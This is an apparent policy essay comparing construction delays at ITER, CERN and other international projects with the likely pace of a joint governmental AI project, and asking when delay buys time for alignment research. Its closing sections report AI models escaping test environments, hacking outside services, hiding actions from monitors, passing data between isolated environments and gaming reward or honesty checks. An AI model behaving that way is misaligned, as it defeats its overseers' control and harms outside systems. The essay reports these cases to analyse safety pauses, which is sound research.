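Under ITER's 2024 plan, the reactor will start in a more complete state and undergo more checks before first operation. IPPLM (2024), a Polish plasma research institute, reported that the proposal combined separate assembly stages and added more component testing before installation. ITER has also opened a facility for testing magnets at low temperature, which it says is meant to reduce technical risk (ITER, 2026).

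The wall that faces the plasma will be tungsten instead of beryllium. Nuclear Engineering International reports that this will cost more at first but should stop early high-power tests from degrading the wall.

One objection is that ITER chose all this only after the cracked pipes and distorted vessel sectors had already made it late. Nuclear Engineering International supports this, reporting that those defects forced the new schedule. With repairs on the critical path, extra tests added little delay, since a year of magnet tests can fit within a three-year repair.

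ITER evidently preferred to keep assembly moving rather than wait to cold-test every magnet. By the time the Council welcomed the start of the magnet test facility in June 2026, crews had lowered five of the nine modules into the pit, each with two of the reactor's main magnets. Most of those ten magnets must have gone in without a cold test at the facility. That may have been sensible if earlier factory tests were good enough, but it suggests that ITER has mostly fitted its added caution around the schedule.

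CERN gave up more, because it had a working collider and chose to run it at about half its design energy. But CERN too had planned to go straight to 5 TeV until a joint melted. In both cases the organisation became more cautious only after an expensive failure. That would be a poor way for a joint AI project to learn if its first serious failure could do irreparable harm.

### What made caution possible

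The cautious choice was easier because one organisation operated the collider and would suffer most if it broke again. CERN didn't need several governments to agree on a beam energy, and its central budget let it move staff and money to the repairs. Its engineers also had a strong reason to be careful, since Myers thought that another major accident "could have been the end of CERN". The expected delay doesn't reflect that risk. If running at 5 TeV had, say, a 10% chance of causing another 15-month stoppage, the expected delay would be only a month and a half, and the higher energy might have seemed worth it.

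The hazard was also measurable. Engineers could measure the copper's resistance, estimate what resistance was dangerous at each energy, and choose an energy at which the measured resistance was safe. Where the measurements were poor, as in the three cold sectors, they could choose a lower energy to allow for the uncertainty. Alignment researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they have no agreed rate below which training a more capable model is safe.

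CERN also knew how to repair the fault. Engineers would solder an extra piece of copper, called a shunt, across every joint, and they could test the repair on a sample in the laboratory first. They could therefore tell when the work was finished and the reason for caution was gone. A government that paused AI training until alignment was solved wouldn't know in advance how long the pause would last.

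CERN may have had a close rival. Fermilab was also searching for the Higgs with the Tevatron, which was the world's most powerful collider until November 2009. In early 2009 some Fermilab scientists thought they had at least an even chance of finding evidence of the Higgs first. So CERN was cautious even though it was in a race it might lose.

But the race gave CERN little reason to take the risk, because the safer plan was probably also the better one for winning. Even at 3.5 TeV, its beams had more than three times the energy of the Tevatron's, and Symmetry's *LHC to start at 3.5 TeV in November* (2009) reported that physicists on the experiments welcomed the plan. The riskier plan would have meant a shorter run in 2010 and a long shutdown the following winter, while the Tevatron was still collecting data.

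Fermilab's Tevatron closed in September 2011, after the US government declined to pay for a longer run. Two days before CERN's announcement in July 2012, the Tevatron's teams reported signs of the Higgs in their final data, but the evidence was too weak to count as a discovery. If CERN had needed two more years, Fermilab might have had a stronger claim to part of the credit, but CERN would have lost only prestige. Governments that saw AI as a matter of national security would have much more to lose by coming second, and holding a system back could give the lead to a competitor that didn't wait.

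## Whether construction delays predict the pace of AI training

Most of the delay in the four science projects arose while people were manufacturing and assembling machines. A joint AI project would also need buildings full of machines, but its central task would be to train AI systems. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a European institution, estimates that the institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. Construction delays are therefore relevant to most of such a project's spending, but they may be a poor guide to how fast it would improve its models once it had the computers.

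### Building once and training repeatedly

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped type of reactor. Engineers build a tokamak only once, from parts that have to fit together. A partly built tokamak can't hold a plasma, so they can't find out how well it works until nearly all of it is in place. A fault in one part can also mean removing others, as when ITER's crews lifted their first module back out of the pit.

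A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In the main training run, a computer feeds the model text, checks how well it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Developers then test the model, train it further to follow instructions, test it again, and use what they learned in the next model.

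AI training runs also produce partial results before they finish. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, has published the settings for a model called Prelude. The full run was to take almost 1.2 million steps, and OpenEuroLLM saved a complete copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 2,400 steps. If the computer fails, the team can go back to the latest checkpoint and lose at most about 0.2% of the run. Each checkpoint is also a working model, and as a quick check the team had every published checkpoint complete four simple sentences in each of 36 languages.

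A finished model can also be a stage in a longer project. According to the University of Edinburgh, EuroLLM, a separate European group, released a 22-billion-parameter text model and planned to extend it to speech, images and video. By contrast, researchers could not have used ITER in 2020 and added the magnets later.

The difference is smaller for the largest training runs. They take months on expensive hardware, so a developer can't repeat one many times if the first result is disappointing. A checkpoint doesn't help much if the data or the design was wrong from the start. Developers reduce this risk by trying ideas on small models. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes a series of models with 2 billion parameters that the consortium trained to find the best mix of languages for larger ones. The main run is therefore somewhat like construction, with a long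 design stage and one expensive attempt, while the later rounds of tuning and testing resemble it much less.

### Data centres are still construction

A data centre needs land, permits, cooling and a lot of electricity, and any of these can delay it. But it is much easier to build than a fusion reactor. Most of it consists of nearly identical racks of equipment from manufacturers with many customers, and the owner can start using one hall while builders finish the next.

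Private companies have built data centres quickly. In 2024 xAI said it had turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe started work on a larger campus for OpenAI in June 2024, and the first two buildings were running about 15 months later, by September 2025. Companies also have delays, but the following one was months long rather than years. In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was behind on a data centre.

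The European Union's AI gigafactories are the closest public example of what a joint AI project would have to build. These are planned data centres in which the EU and its member states will buy computing time from groups of companies and public bodies. The European Commission's president announced €20 billion for them in February 2025. That April, the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) described up to five, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and scheduled the official call to bidders for the last quarter of 2025.

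EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and other participating countries buy supercomputers, later gave the date for the AI gigafactories call as "February 2026 or later" (EuroHPC JU). It issued the call on 30 July 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), seven months after the end of the quarter originally planned.

The call was late partly because the EU first had to change the regulation governing EuroHPC so that it could take on gigafactories. The European Commission dates that change to 16 January 2026, which explains why the call didn't come out in 2025, but not the further six months of delay.

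The deadline for bids has moved too. It was 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives 3 December for one part of the tender and 4 February 2027 for the other. EuroHPC said it chose the February date because member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures and commit their money. This delay clearly came from multinational governance, since the stated reason has nothing to do with chips or buildings.

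When EuroHPC issued the call, it expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the gigafactories operating within 18 months. Choosing the builders would therefore take about two years from the announcement, longer than the building work itself. A company that started building in February 2025 at Abilene's pace would have had a data centre running before the EU asked for bids. This comparison somewhat favours the company, because it leaves out the time developers spend finding land and power before they break ground.

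The EU has had similar trouble with its AI Factories, a network of smaller computing centres. In April 2025 it had selected 13, and the Commission expected them all to be fully operational by the end of that year. In July 2026 EuroHPC was still "overseeing the implementation" of 19, at least six of which were selected after the Commission set that date. Reddel and Pataki call late infrastructure "a chronic problem within the EU" in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. They want a large European AI project, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of building one.

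Construction delays are especially harmful in AI because chips go out of date. Petropoulos and colleagues use an average chip lifespan of four years. If a project bought its chips and then waited a year for an electricity connection, it would lose a quarter of their useful life. It could order the chips later, but then it might have to queue for them.

A late data centre delays training if the project has no other computers to use. A project that hires an existing AI company, as William MacAskill proposes, could train on that company's computers while builders finish the new data centre.

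### Which causes of delay carry over

Governments argued for about two years over where to build JET and for a year and a half over ITER, partly because each project could have only one machine. A joint AI project can split its computers among several sites, so it has more room for compromise. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The EU has raised the maximum number of AI gigafactories from five to seven and expects to put them in at least seven member states.

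Choosing sites could still cause trouble. An informal call for interest in the gigafactories drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. EuroHPC says a country that pledges funds for a gigafactory on its own soil doesn't have to pay if none of its sites wins. Spreading the computers out also creates a technical problem, because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly. Reddel and Pataki would allow at most five campuses, with fast connections between them.

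Depending on one partner is a risk for AI training mostly because of chips, since very few companies can supply the best ones. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. A training team can more easily find a substitute for a particular computer, an option the space station's partners didn't have with Zvezda. OpenEuroLLM spent part of its first year getting its software to run on different supercomputers, so that it wouldn't depend on any one of them.

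MacAskill's proposal would deliberately create some dependence. The data centres would have kill switches that the leader of any founding member could use. The project would also encrypt each model's parameters and give every founding member a part. One method he mentions, Shamir's secret sharing, lets the designers choose how many holders must combine their parts to recover the whole. If any six of the nine founders were enough, the project could continue even if three refused, but any one founder could still stop it with the kill switches. MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept that, and suggests letting each country disable only its own chips.

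Training involves fewer disputes like those over components that slowed ITER, because the team needs computing time, not unique parts. But getting computing time can also be slow. OpenEuroLLM started in early 2025 but didn't receive its main allocation, of over 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers, until that December (OpenEuroLLM (2025)). Three months later its coordinator, Jan Hajič, still described finding enough computing power for the final models as a significant challenge. Ten million chip-hours would keep the 1,024 chips that trained Prelude busy for more than 13 months, while a gigafactory with 100,000 chips could supply that many in about four days. Much of the difficulty is therefore that the consortium has little hardware, which faster procedures wouldn't change.

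Hiring is likely to be at least as hard for a joint AI project as it was for ITER. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a report by the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the difficulty of finding specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that it had also chosen restrictive hiring rules, including nationality requirements. An AI project with such rules would compete for researchers with companies that pay far more.

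The four science projects provide little evidence about delays caused by security clearance. A trained model is a set of computer files that thieves could copy, unlike a fusion reactor. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep the most sensitive work in a secure tier, with in-house teams and very little outside collaboration. They expect that wider clearances and more vetting might become necessary as the systems improve. If each new researcher had to wait months for a clearance, the project could lose time in a way that CERN never did.

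ITER needed three years of repairs because large finished parts didn't fit or didn't last. This cause of delay is the least likely to apply to AI training, where a computer fault usually sets the work back by hours. Delays from approvals also apply to AI, and they may matter more there than in construction.

### How slow approvals affect repeated work

Suppose an AI team works in cycles, each of which ends with a tested model. Let W be the weeks of work in a cycle, n the number of approvals it needs, and L the decision latency in weeks, here the wait for each approval. If work stops during each wait, the length of a cycle is

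T = W + n × L

and the team completes 52 / T cycles a year. With eight weeks of work and three approvals per cycle:

| Decision latency (weeks) | Length of cycle (weeks) | Cycles per year | Share of time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 11 | 4.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 14 | 3.7 | 57% |
| 4 | 20 | 2.6 | 40% |

Lengthening each approval from half a week to four weeks more than doubles the length of the AI cycle and cuts the number of cycles by more than half. The same four-week wait has a smaller proportional effect on a construction project. If the project has ten years of work and needs thirty approvals, each of which holds everything up, the approvals add 120 weeks to 520, or about 23%.

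This result depends on how often each project needs a decision. On average, the AI team stops for an approval after every 2.7 weeks of work, and the builders after every 17 weeks. If the builders stopped as often as the AI team, they would need 195 approvals and spend 15 years waiting. Thirty approvals may also be too few for a project like ITER, which had 99 procurement arrangements by early 2014, though many of those weren't on the critical path. Slow decisions may therefore delay iterative work by a larger proportion, but only if governments insist on approving each round.

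The simple model overstates the loss if the team has something useful to do while it waits. If half of each four-week wait is productive, the waits add six weeks to the cycle instead of twelve, and the team completes 3.7 cycles a year. The team could also run two lines of research and work on one while the other awaits approval, as long as neither needs the other's results.

A team might instead do more work between approvals. A cycle with 16 weeks of work and the same three four-week waits would last 28 weeks, and the team would spend 57% of its time working, up from 40%. But each model would then differ more from the last one anyone had checked, so problems could build up for longer before anyone noticed them.

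On the other hand, slow approvals will matter more if AI systems speed up the research itself, as MacAskill expects them to. Suppose the work in each cycle shrinks from eight weeks to two. The team then completes about 15 cycles a year if each decision takes half a week, but only 3.7 if each takes four weeks. Slow decisions now slow the team by a factor of four, up from about two before the speedup. The committee's approval times could therefore end up setting the pace of the whole project.

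How long a request waits for a decision depends largely on when the decision-makers meet. The ITER Council meets in June and November (ITER, *Project performing to schedule and cost*, 2025). If a council holds two evenly spaced meetings a year, a request that arises at a random time waits three months on average. ITER's meetings are about five and seven months apart, so the average wait is slightly longer, because a request is more likely to arise in the longer gap.

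For the AI team, the wait would usually be more than three months. Suppose one of the three approvals in each cycle must come from a council that meets every 26 weeks, and the other two take half a week each. After one meeting the team needs nine weeks to be ready for the next decision, so it waits another 17 for the council to meet. It can't complete more than two cycles a year, however fast its researchers work. A builder can often foresee a big decision years ahead and put it on the agenda, but an AI team may not know what it wants to do next until it has tested the latest model.

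A council can vote in writing between meetings. It can also let a director decide, as ITER's Council did when it gave Bernard Bigot more authority in 2015. The most important factor is which decisions the governments keep for themselves.

### What the proposals would put to a vote

MacAskill's draft treaty would keep fairly few of the causes of delay found in large international science projects. Members would vote in proportion to their shares of the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Those decisions need not take longer than a decision by one government.

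Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, what limits to set on the values and behaviour trained into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its parameters. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founding members 15% between them, a total of 67%, just over two-thirds. If the eight had equal shares and no other country voted in favour, any one of them could block a decision by refusing. Other members might supply the missing votes, so the margin would often be wider, but bargaining over a major decision could be slow. MacAskill's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, a condition that the draft treaty leaves out.

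Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the company could keep training and testing new models while governments argued about whether to release the last one. In the terms of the model, n could be close to zero for training even if L was very large for deployment. Members would have to approve, by a two-thirds majority, a responsible scaling policy, which is a set of rules that ties further development to safety precautions. But they wouldn't necessarily have to vote again each time the company applied it.

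The project could still be slow in two ways. Demis Hassabis believes that developers need many people to use a model before they can understand it. If he is right, blocking a deployment would slow the next cycle too. The treaty also allows contributions in kind, so members might supply data centres instead of money, which could lead to some of the arguments ITER has had over who pays for a change.

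The European plan by Petropoulos and colleagues has a different weak point. A board of government representatives would make major decisions by a weighted supermajority and leave daily operations to an executive director. To prevent bureaucracy, the director would need the board's permission to add layers of management. But the board would also have to approve "significant scaling" decisions, after advice from a separate group of experts. Training a much larger model would presumably count, so the project would need the governments' approval before training the next model as well as before releasing it.

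The plan doesn't fix how often the board would meet, though the project's leaders would report to it quarterly. If the board made decisions only at quarterly meetings and had to approve every cycle, the team could complete at most four cycles a year, compared with six and a half if each cycle took eight weeks of work and needed no approval. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because most cycles wouldn't involve a significant increase in scale and so wouldn't need approval.

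Petropoulos and colleagues would put most of the scrutiny of individual research programmes at the start. The head of a new programme would have three months to refine the plan and defend it before independent experts. They could then run the programme for five to seven years with a good deal of freedom, subject to reviews at agreed milestones. Three months is about 4% of a six-year programme, far less than the AI team in the earlier example lost by seeking approval in every cycle.

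They also want the project to decide in advance which capability advances would trigger extra checks, even if the checks made it less efficient. Under either proposal, governments could slow the project at chosen points, but unless they did, its ordinary training might go about as fast as a company's.

### AI models that several countries have trained

No group of governments has trained one of the world's most capable models together, but researchers from many countries have built smaller ones. The best-known early example is BLOOM, which a collaboration called BigScience released in 2022. According to ActuIA, BigScience started at the end of April 2021 with more than 250 researchers from about 100 institutions and planned to produce a model within a year. GENCI (2022), the French agency that provides the supercomputer they used, reported that the project grew to more than 1,200 researchers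 from 38 countries in 30 working groups.

BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022, and BigScience's *Updates the BLOOM model card* gives 5 July as the planned end. BigScience expected the run to take three to four months on 416 chips, and the paper *BLOOM* (2022) reports that it took three and a half. The Italian company noze dates the release to 12 July. If the goal was a finished model by the end of April, BLOOM was about two and a half months late, or 20% of the planned duration. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2023) say the whole initiative lasted a year and a half, which makes the overrun about 50%.

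The training run seems to have gone to plan, with the delays coming before or after it. More than ten months passed between the kick-off and the start of training, while the working groups prepared the data and chose the design. Some of that time could be due to involving so many people, but a single company would also have needed time for this work.

BLOOM is better evidence about how scientists work together than about how governments do. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the researchers, and they used one existing computer that France had paid for, so they didn't need several finance ministries to approve a budget. The same arrangement would be much harder today for a leading model, which needs far more chips than BLOOM's 416.

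OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded project with 20 partners, is a closer comparison. *OELLM's Deliverables* gives 31 July 2026 as the date for the first models and 31 January 2028 for the final ones. In March 2026 the consortium hoped to release a model with 8 billion parameters by the summer, while one partner, AI Sweden, expected the first models in the fall. On 22 July its Prelude model was still training, and none of the published checkpoints had reached the last fifth of the run.

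Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* reports that the consortium has since released Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters. The consortium therefore either just met its July date or missed it by a few months at most. Prelude had only been through the main training run when it was released. It couldn't hold a conversation or refuse a harmful request, and the consortium promised to release a further-trained version within weeks. A strict judge might not count the first models as finished until that version.

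| Milestone | Planned | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM: release | About the end of April 2022 | 12 July 2022 |
| OpenEuroLLM: first models | 31 July 2026 | Still training on 22 July 2026, released since |
| AI gigafactories: call for bids | Last quarter of 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| AI gigafactories: deadline for bids | 12 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027 |

The gigafactories have been delayed longer than either model, even though nobody has started building them. This fits the idea that governments delay AI projects mainly when they have to agree on money and sites, and much less once a team has the computers to train a model. But this is weak evidence, because there are only two consortia and a small model is easier to finish on time than one that extends what AI can do.

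The European Commission has also moved faster when there was less to build. In February 2026 it opened a competition to develop an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reported that by 19 June the Commission had chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn. That took about four months, whereas almost 18 months passed between the announcement of the gigafactories' funding and the call for bids. But choosing a developer is easier than training the model, and EUROPA still has to train one more than forty times the size of Prelude.

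Companies working alone also delay or shelve models, sometimes for safety reasons and sometimes because the results are disappointing. In 2025 Meta repeatedly postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta had its own money and data centres and no member governments to consult. If OpenEuroLLM's final models come out after January 2028, the delay alone won't show that having 20 partners caused it.

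## When a delay gives alignment research usable time

A joint AI project could run a year late and still leave alignment researchers no better prepared. Suppose its AI systems are due to reach a certain level of capability in month 24 but reach it in month 36. If alignment researchers keep up their normal pace, they will have done 36 months' work by then instead of 24. But if the approvals that delayed the project also slow the researchers by a third, they will have done only 24 months' work by month 36, the same amount as if the project had been on time.

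### Counting usable time

In general, suppose a milestone planned for month T slips by D months, and alignment researchers work throughout at a fraction s of their normal pace. By the new date they have done s × (T + D) months' work, so the usable time is

s × (T + D) − T

A delay gives alignment research no net gain when s, its pace relative to plan, equals T / (T + D), where T is the planned duration and D is the delay. With a 24-month plan and a 12-month delay, slowing research by a third cancels the gain. With a six-month delay, slowing it by a fifth is enough.

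If approvals slow every task by the same factor, alignment research gains no usable time. When everything takes three times as long, the milestone moves from month 24 to month 72, but the alignment team works at a third of its normal pace and still completes only 24 months' worth of work by then. So anyone who expects slow committees to help needs a reason to think they will slow capabilities work more than alignment work.

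The timing of the slowdown also matters. Each row of the table assumes the same slip, from month 24 to month 36.

| Pace of alignment work | Months of work done by month 36 | Usable time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal throughout | 36 | 12 |
| Two-thirds of normal throughout | 24 | 0 |
| Half of normal throughout | 18 | −6 |
| Normal until month 24, then two-thirds | 32 | 8 |
| Normal until month 24, then stopped | 24 | 0 |
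| Normal until month 24, then one and a half times normal | 42 | 18 |

Slow approvals do more harm than a late interruption because they usually delay work from the start. In the third row, the project is a year late and alignment research is six months worse off than if the project had been on time. The last row describes a pause in which managers move people from other work into alignment research.

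Some alignment researchers would work outside the project. A university group that studies published models doesn't need a council's permission, so it could keep its normal pace and gain the full 12 months. But if governments banned large training runs elsewhere, only the project would have the newest models, and the university group might spend those months studying models that no longer resembled the project's.

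AI progress outside the project shortens the time that a delay gives alignment research. A month of delay may also be more useful late in the project than early, since researchers can then study models closer to the dangerous ones.

### Four kinds of delay

To keep up their pace, alignment researchers need capable models to study, computing power for experiments and enough staff. They also need the authority to act on their findings before a model is released.

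| Cause of the delay | Capable models | Computing power | Staff | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power not yet built | Only existing ones | Scarce | Yes | Yes, while the plan is still open |
| Trained model awaiting approval | Yes | Yes, unless the next training run needs it | Yes | Depends on who decides about release |
| Researchers waiting for access | No | Of little use without the models | Yes, but partly idle | Very little |
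| Deliberate pause with staff reassigned | Yes, if researchers may still run them | Yes, freed from training | More than usual | Yes, if restarting depends on their findings |

If a data centre is late, alignment researchers can still study existing models, much as CERN's detector teams recorded cosmic rays while engineers repaired the collider. They can also change the training plan, because nobody has yet trained the model they are worried about. But if the project has no other computers, their experiments have to wait too.

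A late data centre may also delay the capability milestone by less than the data centre's own delay, because researchers keep improving their training methods in the meantime. For example, if a data centre opens a year late but better methods have cut the planned training run from six months to three, the model is finished nine months late.

While a trained model is awaiting approval, researchers can test the finished system. This is probably the most useful of the accidental delays, provided that the project doesn't start training the next model in the meantime. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow the project to do so, so a long argument about release might not delay the next milestone.

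Testing in a closed laboratory has its limits, as Hassabis has said. If governments have already promised a release date, researchers may also struggle to get their warnings taken seriously, as NASA's engineers did under schedule pressure before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Waiting for access is the worst kind of delay, because it can slow alignment research without slowing anything else. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide their consortium's scientists into separate compartments, with strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Suppose the project has 100 alignment researchers and 40 of them wait six months for clearance. The project loses 20 person-years of alignment work, equivalent to stopping the whole team for 2.4 months. If training continues in the meantime, alignment research gets no extra time to make up for the loss.

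The engineers who train the models would also need clearance, so the milestone might be delayed too. Even then, alignment researchers would gain only if their own wait was shorter or they could do useful work while waiting.

A deliberate pause can satisfy all four conditions, because managers can stop training, leave the existing models running and move people to safety work. But managers can also pause badly, by switching off the models that alignment researchers need or by setting a restart date that can't change in response to the researchers' findings.

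### What OpenAI did with its pauses

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training after their models broke into other organisations' computers. The pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, the company that coordinated BLOOM, and four other services. In response, OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

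OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Other research and product work continued.

During the two weeks, engineers strengthened the barriers around the training computers and extended the software that monitors models for dangerous behaviour. The company also used smaller training runs to study how its models behaved before committing to the large one. This is close to what alignment researchers would want from a pause, because there were still models to study and the results could affect what happened next.

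But some of their own work had stopped too. In mid-August, many tasks involving Astra, OpenAI's next major model, were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure computers. OpenAI was right to move safety and alignment work first, but the need to move it means that some of it had been waiting. If an alignment team can't run its experiments for one week of a two-week pause, it gains at most one week.

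The new safeguards also take computing power for as long as they are in use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the amount needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI reported large improvements in Astra's behaviour. It tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would cheat by attacking the security systems around the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while Astra never did. In separate tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

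These results compare two different models, so they can't show what the pause achieved. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment work, including changes to the earliest stage of training. Astra might have done almost as well without the two weeks. OpenAI also designed and ran the tests itself.

The barriers weren't good enough either. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

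The September pause produced clearer evidence of improvement. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found previously unknown software flaws, and ways to escape their test environments and reach the live internet. In one experiment, agents passed information between isolated environments through tiny differences in processor memory timing (The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses before training resumed.

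Finding and repairing faults like these makes it harder for a model to escape, which is a real gain, but it doesn't make the model behave better. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access, and cites the current state of alignment research as one reason. It restarted because it had stronger barriers, even though the alignment problem remained.

Outsiders haven't confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they said they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

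### What Anthropic did with its pauses

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models gained access partly because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Each training environment consists of a task, a simulated computer and scoring rules. During the pause, Anthropic built software that detects and blocks attempts to break out. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

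The company also paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. These tests are safety work, so for a while the pause reduced what anyone could learn about the models' risks. That may have been worth it, because the models had done the damage during these tests.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune (2026) reports that this move started in April, so it wasn't a response to the summer's incidents. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer.

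The move shows that a company can reassign many people quickly. However, most of them went to security, and protecting a model from theft doesn't make it pursue the right aims. Those who did count as extra alignment staff only if they took over work that alignment researchers would otherwise have had to do.

A less publicised freeze in April probably did more for alignment. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. The company stopped all changes to its main set of environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the checking system. Reviewers flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and the company put these back into use only after they were fixed.

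Anthropic froze changes to the environments for a month but didn't necessarily stop training, so the freeze may have delayed progress by much less than a month. If so, a deliberate pause in one activity can help alignment work while barely delaying the next model. When a project is years late because its members can't agree on a site, the delay is long but alignment work doesn't gain from it.

Anthropic also studied why bad environments matter by training a model on 80 environments that had rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy the program grading it. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not behave as badly.

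The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how much the April freeze helped, because the researchers used only faulty environments, while a much smaller share of Anthropic's main set was faulty. A better comparison would be a model trained on the whole set as it stood before the freeze. Anthropic believes its work that spring is a major reason its released models behave better, but it suspects that the faults it missed contributed to the later incidents.

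The shortest delay was one of the easiest to justify. In February, researchers noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to score well on honesty. They went back to a copy from before the model had learned this, discarding three days of training, then changed the environments and continued. A longer delay might not have helped more, since they had already found the problem and knew how to remove it.

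### Whether a council could stop as fast

In each of these pauses, a single company made the decision in days or weeks. OpenAI told the US administration when it delayed Astra, but a White House official called this voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Counting back 11 days from the restart puts the start of OpenAI's September pause on about the day the company noticed the problem. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

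A council that meets twice a year, like ITER's, couldn't react quickly to a warning if it had to vote on every stop. Whether that matters depends on whether training continues while the governments argue. Suppose the council takes three months to respond. If the project needs permission to stop, it keeps training during those months, which is dangerous. A rule requiring permission to continue would make the same delay cautious, because the project would stop immediately and wait for the council's decision.

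The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would have to show that its models were safe before making them more capable, so disagreement among its members would tend to stop it. MacAskill's project would normally continue despite disagreement. A pause isn't on his list of major decisions, so the United States could order one alone with its majority of the votes, but the other members couldn't order one without its support.

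Founding members could use the kill switches that MacAskill would give each of them. A kill switch would be faster than any council meeting, but it would shut down the data centre and so stop the alignment researchers' experiments too. It could prevent an immediate disaster without providing any usable time. MacAskill's milder alternative, which would let each member destroy its own chips, has the same drawback and is harder to reverse. To give researchers usable time, the project would need a way to stop training while leaving some computers on.

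Miotti (2025) proposes in *Taking control* that governments run drills to measure how long they take to halt a training run or withdraw a released model. The results would be a much better guide to how fast a council could act than ITER's schedule. Members could also let a safety team stop the project and explain its decision afterwards, as OpenAI's staff can. The team could then stop training as fast as a company does.

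Restarting would be harder to delegate. A company can decide for itself that its repairs are good enough, but governments that don't fully trust one another might each want their own experts to check the repairs. That could easily take longer than OpenAI's 11 days. The wait might be worthwhile, because OpenAI's earlier repairs didn't prevent another escape and outsiders hadn't verified all of its later repairs.

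Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that slowing AI development means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than adding a fixed delay. On this view, a council should agree in advance on what researchers must show before training restarts. A pause that lasts until the next meeting would often be too long or too short.

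Companies may not allow themselves enough time for alignment research, because a competitor can overtake them while they wait. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became too powerful for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February, according to Axios. A council with authority over every leading developer would decide more slowly, but it wouldn't have the same reason to end a pause early.

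### Slowing down through a joint project

MacAskill wants a pause at the stage when AI systems can do AI research themselves, for two reasons. The first is that progress could then become extremely fast, and systems that are easy to control could soon be followed by systems that may not be. The second, given in a footnote to the Forethought proposal, is that far more safety work would get done once AI systems could help with it. He thinks people could control such systems while they were only about as capable as humans, even if they weren't perfectly aligned, or could pay them to do the work. This is why he considers a few months at that stage so valuable.

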